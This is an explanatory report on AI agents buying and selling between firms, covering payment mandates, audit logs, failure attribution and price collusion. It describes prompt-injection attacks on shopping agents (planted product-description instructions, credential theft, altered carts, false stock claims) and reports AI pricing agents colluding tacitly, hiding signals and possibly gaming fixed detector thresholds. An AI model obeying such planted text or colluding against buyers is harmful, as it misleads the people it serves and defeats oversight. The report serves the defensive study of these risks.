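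AP2 does not say how long anyone must keep these documents or how a bank can obtain them. Aviv and colleagues also point out that the mandate for a marketplace purchase may name only the marketplace, while a hidden seller sets the terms and ships the goods. A manufacturer that received faulty bearings could then have a complete set of valid signatures that does not identify the supplier.

AP2 also leaves open who bears a loss. Its documentation says that the evidence should help payment networks establish principles of liability. Card networks already have detailed liability rules for human purchases. A cardholder complains to the issuer, which can reverse the payment through a chargeback, and the merchant can contest the reversal with evidence. When a fraudster uses a card online, the merchant generally bears the loss, but the issuer generally bears it if the issuer authenticated the cardholder.

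The usual grounds for a chargeback are that the cardholder did not authorise the payment, that the goods never arrived, or that they differed from their description. A signed mandate helps to settle whether the cardholder authorised the payment. None of these grounds fits well if a supplier's false claim led the agent to buy needlessly expensive bearings, because the clerk approved the order and the goods match their listing.

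### How the card networks' schemes compare

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, focuses on helping merchants distinguish approved agents from unknown bots. The agent's software signs its requests to a merchant's website, much as in Web Bot Auth. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a payment token to use in place of the card number. Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, introduced in September 2025, let one named seller charge up to a set amount before a set time. With these tokens, the payment company issues the proof of authority, whereas AP2 can give the merchant a statement signed with the buyer's own key. None of these signatures or tokens determines by itself who bears a loss. For a card payment, that still depends on the network's rules and the contracts behind them.

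Mastercard also has a framework called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and made compatible with AP2. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classifies it as proof after the fact, which supports a dispute but does not prevent a bad purchase. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, says the framework lets users authorise and control what agents do. Both descriptions can be true, because a signed limit can prevent a purchase only if someone checks it before the payment goes through.

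In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance began work on common standards, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as the first contributions. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation that the group will evaluate and develop further, so a finished standard could differ from AP2 0.2. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, writes that donating AP2 helps Google stay embedded in this market.

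### How much agents pay for today

More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. But AP2 is not widely used. Aviv and colleagues, who published in August 2026, found no complete public deployment to examine and had to build their own.

The card networks are further along. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed business purchases led by agents in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports purchases by AI in travel, retail and financial planning, and that Visa's agent transactions moved from pilot to real deployment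 within a year. He also sees hesitation whenever the stakes are high. Neither account gives the number or value of transactions. Shikiar cites a forecast that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions worldwide by 2030, but FIDO has an interest in the market's growth.

### What happened when researchers attacked AP2

A valid mandate shows that the holder of a key approved certain terms, but not that the agent chose well or that nobody misled it beforehand. AP2's security guidance describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible and relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

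Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested the first version of AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shop with four agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and asked for basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the shopping agent ranked that product first in all ten runs, compared with none of ten without it. In a second attack, they acted as a malicious customer and obtained another customer's data in two of ten runs. Both attacks left AP2's signatures intact. The results come from a small number of runs on a single shopping task.

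Louck and colleagues tested the unmodified sample software for version 0.2. They put the hostile text in a merchant's product descriptions and tried three attacks:

| Attack | What the planted text does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | Tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials |
| Altered cart | Tells the agent to change the order, for example by adding an item | 56% of 50 trials |
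| False fact | Claims, for example, that the cheaper product has been discontinued | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The researchers ran the first two attacks on the default model in AP2's samples, and the third on its successor. The false fact worked on the default model only 23.3 per cent of the time. They also improved the attacks' wording over three rounds, which raised the success rate of the credential attack from 32 to 90 per cent. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker can achieve against an undefended system. No human buyers took part, so the results don't show how many people would notice an altered order on the approval screen.

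The credential attack happens before a cart exists, so no mandate can restrict it. The credential provider could block it by refusing to look up any account other than the one logged in. Google accepted this flaw as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

Signed limits worked well against some altered orders in a separate set of attacks. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling equal to the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling accepted all 597 orders with an unrequested extra item because their totals had not changed. AP2's limit on goods was not part of this check, but it should catch those orders because it permits only listed items. A limit helps only if someone sets it, and AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the limits empty. The software finds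 no violation in an empty list.

Limits offer less protection against false information. Suppose the clerk allows $15,000, and a suitable bearing order would cost $12,000. The supplier's catalogue falsely lists that bearing as out of stock and recommends one that brings the order to $14,500. The agent's order would match the catalogue and stay within the limit. In tests, false claims of this kind misled Google's 17 tested models between 23.3 and 73.3 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41.1 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only 1.2 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 often avoided the error by checking availability with the merchant first. A model can therefore resist the attack, but neither the bank nor AP2 controls which model the buyer uses.

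Louck and colleagues also built a defence that compares the order with the listing the agent saw. It accepted all 68 orders from successful false-fact attacks because the orders matched the listings. They then added a rule that asks the user to confirm any product more expensive than the cheapest match. This flagged all 68 orders, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests that asked for a premium product without stating a budget. The rule does not ask for confirmation when the user has stated a budget. They say that stating a budget therefore removes the interruptions without reducing coverage, but it would also let a misled agent spend up to the budget without asking anyone.

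An attacker may also influence the limits before the user signs them. In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant claims that the purchase may need "headroom" up to $80, and its pricing tool leaves out the payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. The user accepts the explanation and signs, and the merchant charges $80. The attack works only if someone has first weakened the agent's rule for questioning such changes. To prevent it, Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum, warn when no payee is named, and reject a ceiling above the one the user stated.

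### Why the same approach is harder outside payments

Several features of payments make signed approval useful. Merchants and card issuers join a network under contract, so each can find out whom it is dealing with, and a merchant that causes too many disputes can lose the ability to take cards. Software can also easily compare a payment amount with a limit. If a payment that should have been blocked goes through, a chargeback can return the money, and the network's rules determine who bears the loss.

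Suppose instead that the buying agent mistakenly sends the manufacturer's cost estimates to a supplier. There is no bank between the two firms to refuse the transfer, and the supplier cannot unlearn the figures. The clerk could sign a list of files the agent may share, but the list would help only if the software that sends files enforced it.

Paying an agent for work raises another difficulty. A mandate could fix a sourcing agent's fee and deadline, but software can't tell from a signature whether the agent searched diligently or favoured a supplier that paid it a commission. A refund would return the fee but wouldn't make up for the week the manufacturer lost. A marketplace operator could partly address this by holding the fee until the manufacturer accepts the work and by settling disagreements, though someone would still have to judge the quality.

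Some payments also lack these protections. AP2's samples include purchases through x402, a cryptocurrency payment protocol from Coinbase. A cryptocurrency transfer generally has no card issuer that can reverse it, so even if a manufacturer could prove that its agent had exceeded the clerk's limits, it would still have to persuade the seller to return the money.

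## Can organisations reconstruct afterwards which agent did what?

Suppose the buying agent orders bearings for delivery by Friday, but they arrive on Monday, after the production line has stopped for lack of them. The manufacturer, the supplier and the freight firm each have a complete log of their own agent's actions. The manufacturer's log shows order 7731, confirmed for Friday. The supplier's log shows sales order S-204, dispatched on Friday. The freight firm's log shows load 88, which left on Sunday with goods from several customers. The supplier handed over three loads that Friday, and no number appears in more than one log, so nobody can tell which load contained order 7731.

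### What a joinable record contains

The firms can join their logs if every record of a deal carries the same transaction identifier. The buying agent's software could generate a long random number when it opens the deal, and the marketplace could reject any later message that lacks it. The freight agent would record a list of these numbers for each lorry, since one lorry carries many orders.

A record also has to name the agent that acted, its principal, the authority it used, the policy in force and the time. It should include the version of the policy that applied, in line with Tallam's requirement that records make sense without live systems. Clocks at different firms may differ by minutes, but an investigator can put the exchange in order without them if each message includes the hash of the message it answers.

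Besanson's SARC framework, which builds rules into the software around an agent, attaches six attribution fields to every action. If the buying agent chose a supplier and an outside sourcing agent placed the order, the fields might look like this:

| SARC field | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals and agents | Clerk, buying agent, sourcing agent |
| Planner, which chose the action | Buying agent |
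| Executor, which carried it out | Sourcing agent |
| Tool | The marketplace's ordering service |
| Authority at that moment | Bearings only, up to $20,000 |
| Rules checked, with results | Approved supplier: passed. Spending ceiling: passed |

The last field lets an investigator distinguish an action that passed a check from one that nobody checked. The six fields don't include a timestamp or an identifier shared with other firms, so the marketplace would have to require those separately.

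SARC arranges the records as a tree. When the buying agent hands over a task, the sourcing agent's records all go under the entry for that handover. A one-line summary of the sourcing agent's work would take less space but would hide who made each choice and with what authority. After many handovers, every action still has a named agent, but its link to the original principal is hard to follow. Besanson calls this attribution dilution. An attacker who can influence when agents delegate might lengthen the chain on purpose, a problem Besanson leaves open.

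SARC's checking program found no structural gaps in the logs from Besanson's purchasing simulation. But SARC's own software produced those logs, and the simulation did not involve other firms. Besanson also leaves open how the framework would work in a market where the firm does not control the other agents. The sourcing firm would have to agree to share its part of the tree, and it may not want customers to see how it picks suppliers.

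### Making changes to a log detectable

The supplier runs its own log, so it could change the dispatch date after the manufacturer complains. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. The software computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. If the supplier changes record 3, h(3) and every later hash change. The supplier could recompute them all, so the chain reveals the change only if someone else already has one of the original hashes. If the supplier sends its latest hash to the marketplace every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour's records without detection.

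A hash chain is inconvenient when a dispute concerns a single record. To prove that record 3 belongs to a chain of a million, the supplier would have to provide data on every later record up to the hash that the marketplace holds. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes every record, then combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains:

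parent = H(left child, right child)

In a tree of eight records, the supplier can prove that record 3 is included by providing the record and three hashes. One is the hash of record 4, one covers records 1 and 2, and one covers records 5 to 8. The marketplace combines them and compares the result with the root it received earlier. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a million records (about 2^20) need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

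### Receipts and transparency logs

Neither a chain nor a tree exposes an event that the supplier never recorded. Signed receipts can fill this gap for messages between firms. The buying agent's software signs the order, and the supplier's software returns a signed receipt containing the order's hash and the transaction identifier. Each firm then has the other's signature. If the order is later missing from the supplier's log, the manufacturer can show the supplier's signed receipt.

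If the supplier refuses to send a receipt, the marketplace operator could sign a statement that it delivered the order, because the marketplace carries the messages. But the freight agent made its decision to hold load 88 within a single firm, so no other firm has a receipt for that decision.

A transparency log is a shared list that participants can only add to. A firm submits a signed statement, and the log's operator adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt containing the short proof described above. Auditors check that each new version of the tree still contains everything in the previous one. A dishonest operator could show different lists to different people, so auditors also need to compare the roots they received. Certificate Transparency, which web browsers use to help expose wrongly issued website certificates, already works this way on a large scale.

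The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has developed a general architecture for logging signed statements. A SCITT service checks a signed statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt that others can verify. In 2025 the group submitted its architecture document for publication as a standard. The document's main example is the software supply chain, so firms whose agents trade with one another would still have to agree on what to record about an agent's actions.

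A log receipt shows that a record existed by a certain time. To prove that the record was not created before a certain time, the supplier can include the log's latest root in it, because nobody could have known that root earlier.

| Technique | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a key committed to this exact statement | Whether the statement is true |
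| Hash chain, with a hash held by an outsider | Nobody has altered the records up to that hash since the outsider received it | Whether the firm recorded every event |
| Merkle proof | This record belongs to the set with this root | Whether the record is true and the set complete |
| Receipt signed by the recipient | The recipient committed to having received this message | Whether the recipient acted on it |
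| Transparency log with independent auditors | The statement was in the shared log by a certain time | Whether it is true, and what nobody submitted |

The supplier could sign a false record that the bearings left on Friday and submit it to every log while the bearings were still in the warehouse. To expose this, the manufacturer would need evidence from another source, such as the freight firm's signed record of the collection.

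### Finding the faulty step in a log

Even with a complete and genuine record, someone has to read it and find the error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions, for example by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure.

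The labels use a precise definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. Agent accuracy is the share of failures for which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it finds the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times in one run.

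Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error in a log. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. Reading everything at once was best at identifying the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Reading step by step was best at identifying the step where the error occurred, but its average accuracy was only 14.2 per cent. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at identifying the step fell to nearly zero for all three methods.

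By October 2026, accuracy on the same failures had improved considerably. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o but had it trace information backwards from the failed result. The system maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four suspects and asks the model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The table compares results when the model was not given the right answer to the original question.

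| Method | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best of the three 2025 methods in each column | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Of the failures, 58 come from the hand-built system and the other 126 from automatically generated systems, whose logs are much shorter. Without its component for tracing errors from step to step, the newer system found the faulty step in only 1.7 per cent of the hand-built system's failures, down from 32.8 per cent. A log that shows where each piece of information went is therefore likely to be much more useful than a plain list of messages.

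These methods can narrow a search, but they are too unreliable to settle who pays for a late delivery. Even the newest one identifies the wrong agent in about three out of ten failures. The experiments also used agents working together on one task, and none of these agents had a principal with a reason to leave something out of the log.

### What investigators lose when a firm withholds its log

After the late delivery, the manufacturer can see the selling agent's messages but not what the agent read before it wrote them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this situation. It collects 220 failures from three agent systems, with a full record of every input and output. An investigating agent with access to everything, including the correct answer to the task, identified the responsible agent with 65.9 per cent accuracy and the faulty step with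 30.3 per cent. When it had only the agents' outputs, without the inputs or the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54 per cent for the agent and 17 per cent for the step.

The manufacturer's position would differ somewhat, because it has its own agent's inputs and lacks only the other firms' inputs. The method with the best step accuracy, 33.3 per cent, had the investigating agent rerun the system from a suspect step to see whether a change would help. The manufacturer would find this method hard to use, because it can't rerun the selling agent without the supplier's cooperation.

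Even a shared log is of little use if it has the wrong fields. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 simulated failures in which one component picks a valid reference to the wrong item, later components process it correctly, and the mistake appears only in the final check. In the bearing trade, the buying agent might choose the wrong part number, and nobody would notice until the box arrived.

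With the full record, five language models found the step where the error began in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of cases. The researchers then kept only fields that correspond directly to OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. The models still detected nearly every failure, but found the step where it began in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed only the record of which item the component had chosen, no model found the right step in any case. Firms can add their own fields to OpenTelemetry records, so they could avoid this problem by agreeing to log each agent's choices and the sources behind them.

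Zhu and Pu also created pairs of failures that began at different steps but left identical visible records. No investigator could tell the two apart, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Two of the five models named a single culprit every time, even when told to check whether the evidence supported one. A marketplace that used such a model to settle disputes could penalise a firm on insufficient evidence.

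### How far to trust the test scores

To get more test cases with less effort, researchers often plant errors in runs that would otherwise succeed. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures made this way. The cause of each failure is certain because the run succeeded until someone added the error. But planting an error can leave traces in the text that make the error easy to find.

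Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested for such traces. In one group of 311 failures from Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier found every faulty step by looking at each step in isolation. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found 58.8 per cent. In almost every case, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error. Models trained on this group scored at least 99.7 per cent, but when the researchers added harmless reasoning after the error, their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

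On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a classifier of the same kind found 65.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the planted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. A marketplace choosing an investigation tool should therefore test it on real failures from its own trade. Xu and Gao did not audit the 184 natural failures that Zhang and colleagues collected.

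### When a failure has no single cause

Suppose the firms combine their logs and reconstruct everything that happened. The buying agent used "deadline" to mean the day of arrival, but the selling agent took it to mean the day of dispatch. The bearings left the supplier on Friday. The freight agent then held them for two days to fill a lorry, as its rules allowed. Without that delay, they would have arrived on Saturday, in time for Monday's production.

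Any one of three corrections would have prevented the stoppage: the buying agent could have stated that it meant arrival, the selling agent could have confirmed the arrival date, or the freight agent could have sent the load at once. Under the definition used by Zhang and colleagues, the buying agent's unclear order would count as the cause because it came first. Chen and colleagues instead place the failure at the point where an agent responsible for catching an earlier mistake fails to do so. If the marketplace's rules require sellers to confirm arrival dates, the failure under their definition would be the selling agent's, so a different firm would be held responsible on the same evidence.

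Correcting one error may also change nothing. Suppose the supplier didn't pack the bearings until Monday, and the freight agent separately booked the lorry for Monday by mistake. If either firm had avoided its error, the other's would still have stopped the line. Liao and colleagues count an error as decisive only if correcting it would have made the run succeed, so neither error is decisive by their definition.

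Experts disagree about real logs too. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. The specialists often disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code.

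In and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated language models by accepting only one answer. They suggest having several reviewers mark steps and ranking the steps by how many reviewers mark each one. This would help the firms decide what to fix first, but it doesn't determine who should pay. To decide that, the firms need to agree in advance which of them has to check what, and use contract and law to settle the rest.

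### Revealing only the disputed records

Detailed logs need a manageable amount of storage. Suppose the buying agent takes 1,000 steps a day and its model processes 400 kilobytes of text at each one. Storing all the text would take about 146 gigabytes a year, while storing a SHA-256 hash of every step would take about 12 megabytes. The manufacturer could keep the full log on its own servers and send the marketplace only a daily Merkle root, which is 32 bytes.

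Confidentiality is a harder problem. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing an agent's inputs helps investigators a great deal. But the buying agent's inputs include the manufacturer's cost estimates and the highest price it is willing to pay. If the three firms put their full logs in a shared database, each would learn the others' bargaining positions.

To avoid this, a firm can commit to its records now and reveal a few of them later. Its software adds a random string to each record before hashing it, as SD-JWT credentials do, so that nobody can work out the record by hashing guesses. The firm then lodges only the root of the hash tree. After the late delivery, the supplier could hand over the dispatch record, its random string and about 20 hashes. The marketplace can then verify that the record was in the log on Friday without learning anything about the supplier's other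 customers. If the software hashes each field separately, the supplier can also reveal the dispatch time without the price.

The supplier could still reveal the helpful records and leave out an awkward one. This would be harder if the supplier grouped all the records of a transaction under one branch of the tree and the marketplace demanded the entire branch. For records too sensitive to show a trading partner, the firms could appoint a neutral examiner to read them in confidence and report only the findings. The firms would have to trust the examiner with their secrets, since the examiner would see everything in the branch.

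A firm might also claim to have lost a record. The hash proves that the record once existed but can't restore its contents. The marketplace's terms could require the disputed point to be decided against any firm that lodged a hash and cannot produce the matching record.

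## What stops agents from different firms from colluding?

Two suppliers on the bearing marketplace can each make the same bearing for $10. When they compete, the price settles at about $12. Over a few weeks, their selling agents raise it to $15 and keep it there. Both agents have valid credentials, both firms allow their agents to charge anything from $11 to $20, and both logs are complete. The agents pass every check, even though the manufacturer pays about $3 more per bearing than it would if they competed.

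Either supplier is allowed to charge $15. The harm comes from how the two prices depend on each other, so someone has to look at the whole market to detect this kind of collusion.

### How agents can coordinate

The simplest way for selling agents to collude is to agree openly. For example, one writes to the other offering to keep its price above $15 if the other does the same. These messages are evidence of collusion, and a marketplace that carries them can search for such offers or block private messages between sellers.

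Agents can coordinate tacitly, without exchanging messages, by watching each other's prices and adjusting their own. Suppose two suppliers each earn $5,000 a week at the high price and $2,000 a week in a price war. A supplier that undercuts its rival earns $8,000 for one week, until the rival responds. The cut brings in an extra $3,000 once, then costs the supplier $3,000 for every week of the price war. If the war would last longer than a week, each supplier earns more by keeping the high price.

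Agents can also hide signals in messages that look ordinary, so reading the messages will not expose every agreement.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, write that collusion is easier when a few firms meet repeatedly and can see what the others do, the gains are large, newcomers find it hard to enter, and the firms can punish any that stop cooperating. A marketplace that publishes prices lets firms see what their rivals charge, and software can respond to a price cut within minutes.

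### Petrol stations and simulated price wars

Some of the best field evidence concerns pricing software that did not use language models. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Stations that adopted the software raised their margins, but only where they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

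This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since a tool that only helped a station to price better should also have helped a lone adopter. The researchers could not observe how the software worked, so the study does not show how the higher margins came about. The widely quoted 28 per cent increase in two-station markets comes from the 2020 working paper.

Language models can reach high prices without any training on the market. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) describes and repeats an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but could not exchange messages. The researchers compared the results with the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price, and with the price a monopolist would charge.

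The researchers tried two prompts and ran each 21 times. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one stressed protecting profitability and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival can increase sales. Prices ended above the Nash price with both prompts, but were much higher with the first. They then rewound finished runs, inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's notes and ran the next step again. The agent set a higher price, which suggests that such reasoning helps cause the high prices.

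Garra used a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With the second, 29 per cent ended above the Nash price and none above the monopoly price. An innocent choice of words in a firm's prompt could therefore make its agent more likely to collude.

### The Cournot market experiment

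In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether a written rule or automated sanctions could prevent such coordination. Two firms sell two products, and in each round each firm's agent decides how much of each to make. The price of a product depends on the total quantity Q that the firms produce:

P = α − Q/β

Here α is the price at which demand falls to zero, and β determines how quickly the price falls as output grows. In a Cournot market, firms compete by choosing quantities. The agents see up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and keep notes from one round to the next.

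Firms can collude in this market by dividing it, so that each makes only one product. The experiment builds on earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who set α to 100 and β to 2. In one of their settings, each firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. Each firm then earns about $1,444 a round if both compete in both products, and $1,800 if each makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price.

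The researchers measured market division in two ways. One was specialisation, or how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. The other was concentration, which they calculated by squaring and adding the firms' market shares for a product:

HHI = s₁² + s₂²

In the example, this index rises by 86 per cent, from about 0.54 under competition to 1 when the firms divide the market completely. The researchers called collusion severe if concentration was more than 80 per cent above its competitive level, specialisation was more than 150 per cent above its own, or both passed somewhat lower thresholds.

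They used three language models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three configurations both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used different ones. Each of the six configurations ran 15 times under each of three regimes, which makes 90 runs per regime:

- With no governance, the prompt told the agents only to maximise long-run profit.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt also forbade coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply. It warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored.
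- With monitored sanctions, software outside the agents watched the market and could fine or suspend a firm.

The sanctions followed a governance graph, which is a published, machine-readable map of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. The main states are active, warned, fined and suspended. Each round has five steps:

1. Each agent receives a notice of its firm's status, the other firm's status and how to return to good standing.
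2. The agents choose their quantities.
3. A detector looks for four signs in the public market data: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, high concentration and strong specialisation. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
4. If the data cross the thresholds, the detector opens a case, and the published rules determine the response.
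5. A second program, the controller, checks that the graph permits this response, applies it and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite.

A first warning carries no fine, but later fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm must stop producing for a fixed time, such as five rounds. A firm that improves its behaviour for two consecutive rounds earns a credit, which it can use to reduce its fine by one level.

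| Level of collusion | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The sanctions lowered the average in all six configurations. Using different models in the two firms made little difference.

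The threat of sanctions alone did not stop the agents from colluding. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from correcting firms that had already begun to divide the market.

### How far the result carries

The detector and the researchers' measure of success overlap heavily, since both use concentration and specialisation. The notices told agents to spread their output over both products, so an agent that complied would score well even if it found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

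The researchers also knew the demand curve and both firms' costs, so they could calculate what competition would look like. A marketplace operator rarely knows what a bearing costs to make. If two suppliers raise their prices by 10 per cent in the same week, the operator can't easily tell whether they are colluding or steel has become more expensive. Firms can also specialise without colluding, because each has good reason to concentrate on the product it makes most cheaply.

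In the experiment, everyone could see the results and nobody could escape the enforcer, but real suppliers negotiate many prices in private. They can also challenge a fine, move their trade to another marketplace, or return with a fake identity if the operator doesn't check who is behind each account. If the enforcer is an operator that takes a percentage of each sale, it earns more when prices rise, so the firms may want an independent body to run the detector.

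The simulation had only two firms. With ten suppliers, tacit coordination would probably be harder to sustain, but the detector would have many more combinations of firms to check. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list larger markets and direct communication between firms among the conditions that researchers still need to test.

### When a fine deters

A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if the fine it expects to pay exceeds what it gains by colluding. If p is the probability of detection, F the fine and G the gain, the condition is

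p × F > G

Suppose collusion earns a supplier an extra $10,000 a month and the operator has a 20 per cent chance of detecting it in any month. A fine of $30,000 costs the supplier $6,000 a month on average, so collusion still pays. The fine has to exceed $50,000 to make collusion unprofitable. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 50 per cent, any fine above $20,000 would be enough.

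Mistaken fines weaken deterrence because honest firms pay them too. If the operator wrongly fines an honest supplier with probability q, then staying honest saves only the difference:

(p − q) × F > G

With a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken fine, the fine for the supplier in the example must exceed about $66,700. Raising fines to make up for a poor detector therefore also raises the cost to innocent firms.

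In the Cournot example, the larger the fine, the less often the detector needs to catch a firm to make collusion unprofitable. Dividing the market brings each firm an extra $356 a round. The lowest fine is 35 per cent of the firm's $1,800 profit, or $630, so the detector would need to catch the firm in more than 56 per cent of rounds. The highest fine takes the whole profit, which reduces the required rate to about 20 per cent.

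*Position* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from simulated markets in which two or three firms competed on price and a language model acting as a warden set the fines. The fines generally had little effect on collusion, and with some prompts they did not help at all. This may be because they usually came to a few per cent of the firms' profits. A fine that small cannot outweigh a large gain from collusion, even if detection is certain. The market and the enforcer also differed from those in the Cournot experiment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fine.

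A fixed fine also doesn't discourage larger overcharges. Once two suppliers have decided to risk a $50,000 fine, they may as well charge $15 instead of $13. Damages that grow with the overcharge give them a reason to keep the price down. Garra drew this distinction from an economic model by Harrington and tested expected damages on the DeepSeek agents. Damages brought prices close to the Nash price, while a warning in the prompt reduced high prices without eliminating them. Adding an active third seller had the strongest effect. The tests covered one model and one kind of market, but like the Cournot experiment, they suggest that changing what agents earn works better than telling them not to collude.

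### Auditing actions as well as messages

An operator could ask a language model to read agents' messages and flag signs of collusion. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well messages predict what agents do next. Their agents belong to a team with a common goal, such as dividing up software tasks, so the results concern a small group that turns against its team rather than collusion between rival firms.

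All the agents could post on a public channel. The researchers picked two at random and gave them a private channel as well, without suggesting that they collude. They then compared each run with one that had no private channel.

The measure of action uses regret, which is how much better an agent could have done by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the gap between the two groups:

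advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

A positive number means the pair got closer to its best available outcome than the others did. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. In a check on 36 conversations, its scores agreed with the consensus of human readers about as well as an individual reader's did.

The private channel reliably led to more suspicious messages, raising the average message score by 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71), but it did not reliably lead to more collusive actions. Although the pair's advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models tested, the average increase of 0.31 could easily be due to chance (interval from −0.52 to 1.19).

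Some individual models may behave worse. In a follow-up with 50 paired runs, GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant increase in both measures, but Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model after it looked bad in the first test. When they instructed the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models showed an increased advantage.

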